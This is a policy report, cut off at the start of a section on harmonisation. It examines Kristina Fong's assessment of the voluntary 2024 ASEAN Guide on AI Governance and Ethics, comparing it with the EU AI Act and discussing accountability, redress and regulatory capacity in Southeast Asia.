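# Kristina Fong's assessment of the 2024 ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

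## What does the ASEAN Guide ask of organisations, and what has Fong written about it?

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics ("the Guide") is a voluntary handbook for organisations that design, build or use artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten member countries, endorsed the Guide at a meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. In ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2024), they called it a "practical and implementable tool" for the trusted deployment of AI.

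Kristina Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, has followed the Guide since before its release. She studied economics at the London School of Economics and worked at the World Bank before joining the institute in June 2023, according to her ISEAS staff profile. She is now a Fellow at the institute's ASEAN Studies Centre, according to its commentary site, Fulcrum.

Fong has written three papers on the subject. In August 2023, six months before the Guide's release, Fong (2023) asked in *ASEAN's New Dilemma* whether the member states were ready for a common AI policy, and predicted a non-binding one based on "best practices by design". In June 2024, Fong (2024) gave her fullest assessment in *From Paper to Practice*, where she weighed the Guide's strengths and gaps and proposed public policies to go with it. In February 2026, she reviewed how AI rules across the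 region had developed since then. Fulcrum published an adaptation of that paper as *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*

### Origins and scope

The idea of a regional guide began as a small part of the *Digital Masterplan 2025* (ASEAN, 2021), a programme for the region's digital economy. "Enabling Action 2.7", listed under the aim of better broadband, combined guidance on AI ethics with a policy on radio spectrum for the Internet of Things, the network of connected devices. Most of the passage concerns an airport that has to choose between competing wireless technologies. Two sentences deal with AI, and the second suggests a regional guide "to promote understanding and trust". ASEAN rated the whole action as of medium importance, and its measures of success included the extent of Internet of Things deployment and the revenue from it.

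By February 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, ASEAN's member states had agreed to write the guide. Fong writes that the drafters sought views from all of them, from industry and from ASEAN's "dialogue partners", the outside powers with which it has formal ties. ASEAN says the drafters also consulted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) and the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019). The Guide draws more visibly on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition dates from 2020. The law firm Linklaters found the same four core components in both frameworks (*Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*), and the self-assessment form at the back of the Guide adapts a Singaporean one.

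The Guide covers "traditional" AI, by which ASEAN means systems that mainly recommend, filter or predict. Its recommendations to governments include a few pages on generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. Those pages list six risks, including deepfakes and the leaking of training data, and propose separate guidance, which ASEAN issued as a supplement in 2025. One of the Guide's examples also involves generative AI, describing how Singapore's government supervises its own products built on large language models.

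The Guide is also limited to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The phrase could mean that the Guide covers dual-use systems or that it excludes them along with military ones, and ASEAN does not say which.

### Seven principles

The ASEAN Guide divides the organisations it addresses into developers and deployers. Developers design, code or produce AI systems, and deployers use or implement them, whether they were built in-house or by an outside firm. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, for example, the bank is the deployer and the firm that sold it the model is the developer. Most of the duties under the seven principles fall on deployers.

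The first principle is transparency and explainability, which Fong's 2024 paper lists as "transparency and simplicity". Transparency means telling people that an AI system is in use, what data it draws on and what part it plays in a decision. An online shop, for example, would tell customers that its recommendations depend on their purchase history. Explainability means giving the reasons for a result in terms the audience can follow. A hospital system that predicts cardiac arrest would show doctors which factors, such as age or blood pressure, weighed most. Some models are "black boxes" that nobody can readily explain. For these, ASEAN accepts substitutes, such as an account of the decision's effects, records that allow an audit, or evidence that the system gives the same result in the same circumstances. It also accepts secrecy in some cases. For example, a bank need not reveal to fraudsters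 how its fraud detection works.

Under its principle of fairness and equity, the ASEAN Guide asks deployers to test their systems regularly for bias and correct any they find. Training data should represent the people the system will affect, so a system for schools needs data on students of different genders and ethnicities. Organisations should avoid basing decisions on characteristics such as gender or ethnicity, but they may use these characteristics to check whether outcomes are biased.

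The principle of security and safety covers both accidents and attacks. Deployers should assess risks before release and make sure that a person can step in, or that the system can shut itself off safely, when it makes a dangerous decision. The driver of an autonomous car, for example, should be able to take back control at any time. Attacks include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. The defences are mostly ordinary cybersecurity measures: encryption, access controls, penetration tests and a plan for responding to incidents.

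Human-centricity, the broadest of the seven principles, means that AI should benefit people and should not exploit the vulnerable. ASEAN advises designers to avoid "dark patterns", which are interface tricks, such as default settings that share users' data, that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Deployers can first try a system on a small, varied group of internal users. They should also assess how it will affect jobs and consider redesigning the work around it.

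Under the Guide's privacy and data governance principle, organisations should obtain consent, or have another legal basis, before they use personal data. They should also collect no more data than they need and control who has access to it. Much of this restates national data protection law, and the Guide lists the relevant statutes of six member states. ASEAN also warns that a data protection impact assessment, a standard exercise in privacy law, is too narrow to assess AI risk.

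The principle of accountability and integrity makes deployers answerable for their AI systems' decisions and for complying with the law and ethical principles. It calls for clear internal reporting lines and, at a minimum, for staff to document and correct errors. The last principle, robustness and reliability, requires a system to cope with faulty or unexpected input and to perform consistently. Deployers should therefore test it rigorously across a range of conditions before release.

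### From principles to procedure

The governance framework turns these principles into tasks and has four parts. The first, internal governance, covers who makes decisions. ASEAN suggests a board or committee with members from fields such as law, ethics and technology, and a process for referring riskier projects to a body with more authority. Singapore's government is one example. Its product teams may experiment freely with language models, but they need approval from a central working group before outside users test a product, and again before the full launch. ASEAN acknowledges that a standing committee may be too onerous for a small company, which can focus on managing the risks instead.

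The second part, on human involvement, contains the Guide's central procedure. A deployer first states what the system is for, then asks how severe the possible harm is, how many people it could affect and how likely it is. The number of people matters because some harms appear only at scale. For example, if enough investors follow the same AI stock tips, they can make a market more volatile. The deployer then plots the probability of harm against its severity on a grid, which gives one of three levels of human involvement.

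| Risk level | Rating on the grid | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low severity and low probability | The system may run with minimal intervention, though users must still have information about it |
| Medium | No fixed rating; depends on the system and the industry | Full or supervisory control |
| High | High severity, high probability or both | Close control, so that the system cannot make dangerous decisions alone |

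Taken literally, the definition of high risk covers three of the grid's four cells and the definition of minimal risk covers the fourth, which leaves no cell for medium risk. ASEAN provides no scores or thresholds to resolve this. What counts as harm and how to calculate its severity and probability depend on the sector and context. Deployers may also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible and whether those affected can obtain redress.

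Organisations use the rating to help choose between three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can take over, as in self-driving cars that still need an attentive driver. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can override it, as when an online platform promotes products to its users.

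A system that predicts illness in patients rates as high risk because a mistake could damage someone's health, and ASEAN expects the threshold for severe harm to be lower in healthcare than in online shopping. The doctor therefore stays in the loop and makes the diagnosis, and must understand enough about the prediction to judge it. ASEAN warns of "automation bias", the habit of approving whatever a usually accurate system proposes, which would leave the doctor without a real role in the decision. The level of human involvement also depends on what is feasible, so a high-risk system does not always have a person in the loop. In high-speed financial trading, for example, no person could approve each decision in time.

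Firms can adapt the scheme. The consultancy EY, one of six organisations whose practices the Guide describes, sorts its models into high, medium and low risk and sets the degree of monitoring and human oversight accordingly. Singapore's government judges the risk of its language-model products by their task and audience. It considers products that answer factual questions riskier than language tools, and public products riskier than internal ones.

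Operations management, the third and longest part, covers five stages of a system's life: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, modelling, analysing the outcome, and deployment with monitoring. Organisations should carry out the risk assessment at the start, before collecting data. At the data stage, developers and deployers should record where the data came from and check for several kinds of bias, including proxy bias, in which a model is not given people's race but infers it from details that correlate with it. Before release, they should check that the system does what they built it for and does not disadvantage particular groups. Gojek, an Indonesian platform for transport, payments and other services, tests each new version of a model offline against fixed benchmarks, where a failure cannot harm customers. After release, deployers should watch for "drift", a decline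 in performance when live data no longer resemble the training data. ASEAN also asks organisations to monitor energy consumption.

The last part covers communication with users, employees and other people affected by a system. A company with an AI chatbot should tell customers that they are not talking to a person. It should give people a channel for complaints and corrections, and a chance to have a human review any fully automated decision that could affect them significantly. The deployer decides whether users may opt out of the AI altogether, considering the possible harm, the alternatives and the cost of running two systems side by side.

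Deployers who buy AI systems may not know how they work. ASEAN advises them to include contract terms that require the developer to disclose what data it used, how it built the model and what safeguards it added. Such a contract may not be available for open-source or off-the-shelf products, in which case the deployer has to judge how much the missing information matters. For example, a deployer that doesn't know which populations a facial recognition system was trained on can't tell whether it will work on the local population.

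### The self-assessment form and the voluntary clause

Annex A puts all this into a twelve-page form with columns for questions, practices to consider and the organisation's responses. The questions begin with the purpose of the system and then follow the four parts of the framework. Some need a yes or no, such as whether senior management takes part in AI governance, while others are open, such as the one on the probability and severity of harm. Operations management has 23 questions, more than the rest of the form combined. The guidance is uneven. For the questions on whether a dataset is relevant and up to date, the column of suggested practices reads only "N.A."

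The form has no score or pass mark. ASEAN advises deployers to keep completed risk assessments for audits and in case an individual or another organisation challenges the system. It also invites them to skip questions that do not fit their business.

Filling in the form is optional, like everything else in the Guide. In the conclusion, ASEAN recommends that member states, developers and deployers apply the provisions "on voluntary basis", and adds that they don't change anyone's legal rights or obligations under national law. The Guide therefore creates no new duties for companies, unlike the EU AI Act, which is binding. An organisation that follows the Guide must still check the rules of each country where it deploys a system. The incentives ASEAN offers are trust among customers and the public, and practices in line with international standards.

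Governments are a secondary audience. ASEAN encourages them to train workers, fund research and start-ups, set up a regional working group on AI governance, and consult the Guide when they write policies. It also calls the Guide a "living document" that ASEAN's sectoral bodies should review periodically with industry.

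## Why does Fong prefer a voluntary guide to a law like the EU AI Act?

Fong thinks the ASEAN Guide's "light-touch" approach suits Southeast Asia better than the EU's "heavy-handed" one. Most governments had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU "opted for binding rules instead", as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, six months after ASEAN's ministers endorsed the Guide. Fong argues that ASEAN was in no position to pass such a law, and that detailed binding rules carry risks even where a government can pass them.

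### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans some practices and permits high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, under strict conditions. For some other systems, the main duty is transparency. Chatbot providers, for example, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Most remaining systems pose minimal risk and face few obligations. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have their own rules.

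A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Authorities then monitor the market and can impose fines. A major amendment in July 2026 kept this structure. The law firm DLA Piper describes the amendment as neither a suspension of the Act nor "a wholesale deregulation".

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and border control, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Under the original schedule, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027.

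Other parts of the Act are already in force. The amendment did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

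The Act overlaps most with the Guide in its high-risk rules, since both cover how companies test, supervise and document AI systems that could hurt people. As of December 2026, nobody has had to comply with those rules, so there is little direct evidence on whether they work better than ASEAN's advice.

### Could ASEAN have passed such a law?

Unlike the EU, ASEAN has no parliament that can pass laws for all its member states, so Fong predicted in 2023 that any regional AI policy would be non-binding. She also pointed to the gaps between ASEAN's members. In 2021, 98 per cent of people in Brunei used the internet, compared with 44 per cent in Myanmar. Singapore had about 128,000 secure internet servers per million people, and Myanmar had 14. Four of the ten members had no AI strategy. Given such differences, she wrote in 2024, "a more ambitious endeavour would miss the mark".

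*Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, identifies the same obstacles. It notes that ASEAN has limited powers of enforcement and that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are still at an early stage with AI. According to the institute, it is also unclear whether the region's varied national approaches were only a temporary necessity.

ASEAN could not legislate because it has no parliament, but binding rules are still possible in Southeast Asia. National governments can pass their own laws, as Vietnam did in December 2025. They can also negotiate agreements with one another, such as the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which covers digital trade and incorporates the Guide's seven principles, according to GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* An agreement can give less prepared countries more time, which would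 address some of the differences that worry Fong.

Her point about capacity is harder to answer, because a law achieves little if no one can enforce it. But a voluntary guide needs companies that are able to follow it, and Fong found that countries with well-prepared governments do not always have well-prepared companies. She compared an index of government readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights with a survey of businesses by the technology company Cisco. Singapore's government ranked first in the region, ahead of South Korea, China and Japan. Yet only 48 per cent of the Singaporean businesses surveyed were fully or moderately prepared, compared with 71 per cent in Indonesia and 69 per cent in Vietnam.

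Fong acknowledges that Cisco surveyed only organisations with at least 500 employees and relied on their own assessments of their readiness. The results therefore leave out small firms, and some of the differences may reflect confidence more than preparation. Capacity alone does not determine what a government chooses. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, although the results, taken at face value, suggest that a law would suit it because the state is readier than business. Vietnam has passed a law, although the same results suggest that voluntary guidance would suit it because large firms feel prepared and the government ranks lower.

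### Do rule-makers know enough?

Fong also argues that people who write detailed rules from above have "imperfect knowledge" of how companies operate and may overlook how much companies' capacities differ, so they may demand too much of some firms and discourage them from developing useful products. This argument would apply even if ASEAN had a parliament. The Guide sets out what a company should address and leaves the company to decide how. Fong calls this approach practical, because it is meant to prevent harm from the start of development, and realistic, because it allows for differences between countries and firms. She would build national and perhaps regional rules from the bottom up.

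Southeast Asian officials had already made a similar argument against the EU. In early 2023, EU representatives toured the region to persuade governments to adopt European-style AI rules, according to LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024). Officials in several countries replied that the EU was pushing for global rules too quickly, before it fully understood AI's risks and benefits. Commercial interests also mattered, and Fong notes that the Guide's launch emphasized business innovation over other factors.

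In 2024 Fong had little evidence that binding rules would hold back innovation. She named no product that a law had kept off the market, and the AI Act was not yet in force. An amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since provided some. In its preamble, EU lawmakers admit that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", which they attribute mainly to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. Those delays are a failure of administration rather than the ignorance of business that Fong describes.

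Two smaller corrections fit her argument better. The original Act obliged all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The EU concluded that this duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones, so providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because the old wording could have classed too many systems as high-risk. In both cases they had misjudged how far a safeguard should reach, as Fong feared. But they corrected it within two years and kept the law, so the amendment is better evidence for writing rules carefully than for having none.

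Thailand is trying another solution to the knowledge problem, a binding law that wouldn't require its drafters to understand every industry. Work on the law began in 2023 with the EU Act as a template, then stalled for about two years because the draft needed adapting to local conditions. The current draft would let each sector's regulators decide which AI uses are high-risk in their field. Writing for Fulcrum in 2026, Fong explained that regulators would decide this because they know their sector's activities better, and because putting a system in the wrong category could stifle business and create needless costs.

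Although Fong prefers a voluntary guide, she wants formal legislation soon for crimes that involve AI. She also expects that governments may later make some of the Guide's safeguards compulsory where the risk is greatest. LawTech.Asia similarly argues that Southeast Asian countries should not copy the EU, China or the United States, and that they can use the Guide as a basis for their own frameworks. On this view, governments can start with voluntary guidance and learn from it what to require.

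### What the Guide gets right, and what could make it fail

Fong credits the Guide with keeping people in control of AI, as well as with being flexible. She says the mechanisms that let a person take over from a harmful system work like a circuit breaker, and that human involvement makes it easier to say who is accountable.

Fong also praises the guide's "ecosystem" approach. Cisco's index divides a company's readiness for AI into strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, talent and culture, and she finds a similar breadth in the guide's seven principles. The idea is that these elements depend on one another. Even an excellent policy on biased lending, for example, will do little if a bank's data are poor or its loan officers have never heard of the policy.

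The Guide also gives governments, including those with no AI policy of their own, a common starting point for discussion. Fong considers a shared minimum of safeguards important because AI systems cross borders easily.

A law could have the same strengths; the EU Act, for instance, also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The voluntary approach differs in the freedom it leaves to companies, and Fong warns that this freedom could make the Guide ineffective. In 2023 she had already written that ASEAN's strategy should be more than "symbolic". The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* also concludes that the Guide's effect will depend on how closely member states refer to it. Fong proposes that a regional working group track governments' progress, but she doesn't suggest a way to find out how many companies follow the Guide, which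 one would need to know to tell whether her warning has come true.

### Costs, skills and small firms

Fong's main practical concern is cost. A company that follows the Guide may need technical, risk-management and compliance staff. She cites a Ponemon Institute study which found that large companies spend more on compliance in total, but the smallest spend the most per employee. A large bank can spread the cost of a compliance tool across thousands of employees and keep its own specialists, while a small firm may have to hire consultants. The study covered data protection rules, so it shows a likely pattern rather than the cost of following the Guide, which Fong does not estimate.

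Going without safeguards can also be expensive. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, 16 per cent of firms said their worst recent data breach cost between $500,000 and $999,000, and another 16 per cent said between $1 million and $9 million. Fong adds that a reputation for safe AI could help a company compete abroad.

A small firm can avoid the cost of following a voluntary guide by ignoring it. Fong worries that larger rivals will then be better able to use AI and protect their customers, widening the gap between large and small firms. The Tech for Good Institute's *Navigating AI Governance and Ethics Across ASEAN* also finds that the Guide's difficulties affect micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs) most. A small firm could not opt out of a binding law, so cost is a stronger argument against an EU-style law than against the Guide. However, lawmakers can reduce the burden. The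 AI Act has special measures for small companies, and the 2026 amendment extends some of them to companies that have just outgrown that category.

Money alone may not be enough, because specialists are scarce. Fong cites an estimate by ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, that the world was short of four million cybersecurity workers in 2023, 2.7 million of them in the Asia-Pacific region. Privacy specialists are also hard to find. In a survey by ISACA, another professional association, 41 per cent of vacancies for compliance and technical privacy roles took more than three months to fill.

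These figures are only a rough guide to Southeast Asia's problem, because they cover the much larger Asia-Pacific region and only one of the skills that AI governance requires, cybersecurity. Some employers were also cutting back on security, so a lack of candidates does not fully explain the shortage. In the ISC2 survey, 47 per cent of respondents reported layoffs, budget cuts, hiring freezes or similar measures over the previous year.

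Fong's first remedy is to phase in the safeguards by level of risk, as the EU does and Thailand proposes, so that firms do not have to pay for everything at once. Governments could rank systems by the harm they might do or by how much sensitive data they collect. They could also begin with industries such as finance and healthcare. Fong also suggests that governments offer MSMEs temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training, which would save them consultancy fees in the long run. Her last suggestion is more regional templates, like the model contract clauses ASEAN already provides for sending data across borders.

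The Guide already contains part of the first remedy, in its risk matrix and in the flexibility ASEAN gives small companies over governance committees. But it doesn't list which uses belong in which risk tier, so a small firm has to classify its own uses, which takes the kind of expertise that Fong says is scarce. ASEAN could publish such a list without making anything compulsory.

### A small lender under both systems

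A hypothetical case, not taken from Fong or ASEAN, shows the difference a list makes. A lender with twenty employees buys an AI model that scores applicants for small business loans. The Guide mentions creditworthiness as an area where AI could perpetuate discrimination but does not give credit scoring a risk level.

The lender might reason that its loans are small, rejected applicants can go elsewhere and the model is rarely wrong. It could then rate both the severity and the probability of harm as low and let the model decide alone. A more cautious lender could follow the same ASEAN procedure, rate the risk as high and have a loan officer make each decision. It might reason that a wrong refusal could close a family's shop, and that the same error could affect hundreds of applicants from one ethnic group.

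The cautious lender would also ask the developer about the training data, compare refusal rates between groups, tell applicants about the model and offer them a human review. It could do all this without an ethics committee. If it later dropped half of these steps to save money, it would face no penalty under the Guide, although national law would still apply.

In the EU, the same lender could not choose the low rating. The Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From 2 December 2027, the model's supplier will have to put it through a conformity assessment and have practices for detecting and correcting bias. The lender will have its own duties as a deployer, and authorities will be able to penalise either company. Until then, the two systems differ less, because the European lender must support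 its staff's knowledge of AI but does not yet face the high-risk duties.

The Act may also help the lender in Southeast Asia. Fong pointed out in 2023 that EU law can affect companies elsewhere that do business with European ones, as the EU's data protection law already does. If the developer sells the same model in Europe, it will have to check the model for bias, and the lender can ask to see the results.

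## Can a voluntary guide hold anyone to account?

Suppose the small lender's model wrongly refuses a shopkeeper a loan. Accountability could mean that someone at the lender has to explain and correct the mistake, or that the shopkeeper can go to a regulator or a court, which may order the lender to pay compensation or a fine. The ASEAN Guide gives detailed advice on accountability inside the organisation. It leaves external accountability to national law, which in parts of Southeast Asia offers the shopkeeper very little. Fong mainly proposes strengthening the laws that apply after something has gone wrong.

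### Inside the organisation

The Guide makes deployers answerable for their systems' decisions, and ASEAN suggests ways to assign this responsibility to specific staff. Business staff could check that a system follows the company's rules, while technical staff take charge of data, security and errors. Each head of department could answer for the controls in their own area. At Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate whose practices the Guide describes, a management committee that includes the chief risk officer and the data protection officer vets every AI-related process and decision.

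ASEAN suggests keeping an audit trail of a system's development and decisions, or a "black box recorder" that captures all the data going into the system. With these records, the lender could find out whether the refusal came from a typing error, a flaw in the model or a loan officer who approved the model's advice without reading it.

Fong values this clear line of accountability, which ends with a person. But the company appoints the people responsible, writes the rules they apply and decides whether outsiders see the records. Nothing in the Guide forces the lender's managers to find out why the model refuses shopkeepers if they don't want to know.

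### What an outsider can demand

The lender itself would run the complaint and review channels that the Guide recommends. ASEAN says only that a human review is "reasonable". If the reviewer upholds the model's decision, the Guide provides no outside body to appeal to.

The Guide also does not specify who pays for harm. ASEAN advises companies that buy AI to sign contracts that "allocate liability in a manner agreed between parties". Such a contract determines whether the lender or the developer bears a loss, but the shopkeeper is not a party to it. ASEAN does not recommend that national governments set up a regulator or pass a liability law.

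ASEAN calls the allocation of responsibility and liability for generative AI an area "worth exploring". The 2025 supplement goes little further. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, it recommends that ASEAN help developers, deployers, regulators and others reach a common understanding of shared responsibility. It makes no recommendations for national governments.

Governments can still act on their own. By mid-January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had banned xAI's chatbot, Grok, according to RSIS's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* (2026). A few months earlier, Trajano's *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (2025) noted that no ASEAN country had a dedicated, binding AI law. A state therefore doesn't need an AI law to stop a product. But a ban doesn't compensate the people a product has harmed, and few governments would ban a product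 for misjudging one shopkeeper.

### Rules for after the harm

Fong describes the Guide as mainly preventive and wants governments to add ex-post rules, which give victims redress or punish wrongdoers after harm occurs. People who intend harm have no reason to follow voluntary advice, and Fong points out that criminals were already using AI for cybercrime and misinformation in 2024.

Fong would begin with existing laws, because drafting new ones is slow. Governments could add provisions on AI-generated content to copyright law and regularly update their rules on electronic commerce. She wants formal legislation quickly for crimes committed with AI. She would also strengthen regulators, legal institutions and law enforcement so that people's right to redress is enforced.

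Indonesia has already adapted an existing law in this way. Its amended law on electronic information and transactions treats AI as an "electronic agent" and holds the operator liable unless someone proves the user was negligent, as Trajano explains. When Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025, it also updated its intellectual property and cybersecurity laws to cover AI incidents, according to Fulcrum.

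Ex-post rules could also give companies a reason to follow the Guide. A lender that may have to pay for discrimination is more likely to test its model for bias, and its records could help it prove that it took care. But records of a careless decision would help the person suing, so a cautious lawyer might advise companies to keep few records unless a law requires them.

Victims also need to know that something went wrong before they can seek redress. Disclosure under the Guide is voluntary, so the shopkeeper might never learn that a model made the decision. Even if the shopkeeper found out and sued, the shop might close before a court heard the case. Fong suggests amending copyright law as a first step, but that would help writers and artists, not the shopkeeper.

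Fong suggests that governments could use grants and co-funding to encourage start-ups to build tools that identify deepfakes. They could also subsidise training in red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### The legal building blocks

A government can only amend laws it already has. In 2023 Fong identified four regulatory "building blocks" for AI policy: data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and consumer protection. She then checked which of these laws each of ASEAN's ten members had. Every country had a copyright law, but Brunei and Myanmar were still preparing data protection laws, and Cambodia and Myanmar were preparing cybersecurity laws. Brunei and Laos still needed consumer protection rules for online trade.

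The existing laws had gaps too. Copyright law covered traditional infringement, but the region's legislation on fake or misleading AI content was underdeveloped. Fong wanted every country to reach a "minimum threshold" and suggested that the coming ASEAN guide could provide a timeline, but the published Guide did not include one.

Fong also warned that people may see the enforcement of fake news laws as oppressive. Malaysia passed such a law in 2018 and repealed it about a year later. The quick legislation on AI crimes that she later called for carries the same danger, because a hastily written law may define the crime too broadly.

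Some of the gaps remained in early 2026. Brunei had issued its data protection order, but Fong reported for Fulcrum that Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had yet to implement data protection laws and that their enforcement of cybersecurity rules was weak. Cambodia was on this list because Fong was applying a stricter test than in 2023, when she counted a single article of its e-commerce law as data protection, and not because its protections had weakened.

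Myanmar passed a cybersecurity law in 2025. Trajano says that the law focuses on digital platforms and national security, and that censorship is one of the things holding the country back. A government can therefore pass the kind of law on Fong's list without giving a wronged customer any new protection.

The larger economies have been more active. Between 2024 and mid-2026, Indonesia brought its data protection law fully into effect and Malaysia enacted an Online Safety Act, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia Infographic*.

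### Where institutions are weakest

Laws also need institutions that can apply them. Fong compares ASEAN's members using World Bank percentile ranks for rule of law and regulatory quality. A country's rank is the percentage of countries worldwide that score lower. Rule of law covers matters such as courts, police and contract enforcement. Regulatory quality is a government's ability to make and carry out sound rules for business.

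| ASEAN members | Rule of law | Regulatory quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-income (average) | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Upper-middle-income (average) | 57.5 | 63.9 |
| Vietnam | 48.6 | 38.0 |
| Laos | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| Cambodia | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Myanmar | 5.8 | 11.5 |

Fong concedes that, for now, ex-post rules may be viable only in the more developed economies. This seriously limits her proposal, because redress would be least available where institutions are weakest. She advises countries that are behind to start by improving their basic laws, which is sensible but slow and doesn't help people harmed by AI in the meantime.

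The scores are only a rough guide, because the World Bank compiles them from surveys and expert judgements about government in general. They don't show how well a court would handle a claim about AI. Fong groups Vietnam with Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, but its rule-of-law score is much closer to the upper-middle-income average than to any of theirs, so it may be able to offer redress sooner than the grouping suggests. The comparison also omits the Philippines, a lower-middle-income country.

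### Data-protection authorities as supervisors

A government that wants to enforce AI rules could use an agency it already has. In her 2026 article for Fulcrum, Fong discusses having data-protection authorities supervise AI. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, has encouraged governments to let those authorities monitor the market under the AI Act. Privacy officials from the G7 countries support the idea because data-protection staff have already written guidance on AI, assessed its effects and dealt with breaches.

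Fong also gives examples from Asia. South Korea's authority issued guidelines on generative AI in August 2025. Singapore's authority helped produce the country's Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. But in both cases the authorities were giving advice, and an authority that writes good guidelines may still be poor at investigating companies.

Fong acknowledges that supervising AI would require new skills. Data protection staff would have to follow the whole AI supply chain, not just the data that goes into a system, and work with competition and consumer protection agencies. She thinks Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are best placed to do this, and that weaker authorities would need more staff and money first. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste would also need data protection laws to enforce.

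This kind of supervision could miss governments. In some Southeast Asian countries, the main data-protection oversight does not cover the public sector, as Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues found in *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (2025), a Cambridge policy brief. If a welfare agency turned the shopkeeper away based on a model's output, the supervisor might have no power to investigate.

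### Over-reliance and other gradual harms

Some effects of AI are hard to blame on any one company. Fong worries that people who rely too much on AI may lose some of their ability to think critically and may come to trust systems that seem lifelike and empathetic. She also mentions the subtle influence of dark patterns. She wants policymakers to monitor these psychological changes across all parts of society and tighten or loosen safeguards in response. Developers would use the findings to improve their systems.

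A court could do little about these effects, because someone who has gradually come to depend on a chatbot may be unable to identify a single injury. Company procedures may not help much either. Fong notes that ethical aims are harder to build into procedures than governance aims, because ethics depends on value judgements. Monitoring is a reasonable first step, but she does not specify what to measure or how large an effect would justify a stricter rule.

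### The case for binding rules

Several analysts want binding rules on AI itself, as well as redress under existing laws. Trajano, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argues that without such rules, bad actors have gaps to exploit and disputes over AI are harder to resolve. Clear rules could also attract investors. Trajano accepts that voluntary guidance was a pragmatic start, but thinks countries should adopt binding rules once they are ready. Trajano thinks Singapore is ready now and risks setting a bad example if it does not lead.

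Roupakia and colleagues would focus on high-risk systems, particularly in public services. They urge governments to turn the Guide into national law, with safeguards that independent oversight bodies have the power to enforce. They would also ban mass biometric surveillance and social scoring.

Fong argues that accountability builds public trust. In a 2021 poll, 33 per cent of Southeast Asians expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of people worldwide. Optimism was higher in countries with stronger AI governance and a greater capacity to implement it. But the poll predates both ChatGPT and the Guide, and a correlation between countries cannot show that enforcement creates trust.

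In *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026), the commentator Kyle Dane Ballogan calls for a binding agreement among ASEAN's members. He cites their 2002 treaty on cross-border haze as a precedent and suggests learning from the EU's phased timetable because members' capacities differ. The haze treaty shows that ASEAN countries sometimes accept legal obligations to one another. But a binding AI agreement would apply to governments, so each country would still need a regulator or a court to apply the rules to a company like the lender.

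Fong's work suggests a similar reply to all these proposals. A binding AI law needs capable institutions, just as rules applied after harm occurs do, and it may need more of them if officials have to check companies beforehand. In Myanmar or Cambodia, there may be no institution able to provide the protection a strict law requires.

In CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, Hpone Thit Htoo, a research intern at the American think tank, writes that the lack of binding enforcement may limit the Guide's power to deter. But he points out that Singapore ranks 2nd in the world for government AI readiness and Myanmar 143rd, a gap that may make a uniform approach "impractical, if not impossible".

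This reply does not work for Singapore, which on Fong's own evidence has the region's best-prepared government. Fong is already open to binding rules for the riskiest uses of AI, so she and Trajano disagree mainly about how soon a capable state should adopt them and how much it should require of companies before anyone is harmed.

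## Has the Guide brought Southeast Asia's AI rules closer together?

A developer that sells the same credit-scoring model to lenders in Brunei, Singapore and Vietnam faces three sets of rules. Governments can make this easier by harmonising the rules, which means making them the same or nearly the same. They can also make the rules interoperable, which means the rules still differ but a firm can reuse work it did for one set, such as bias tests and records, to comply with another. ASEAN wrote the Guide to promote interoperability.

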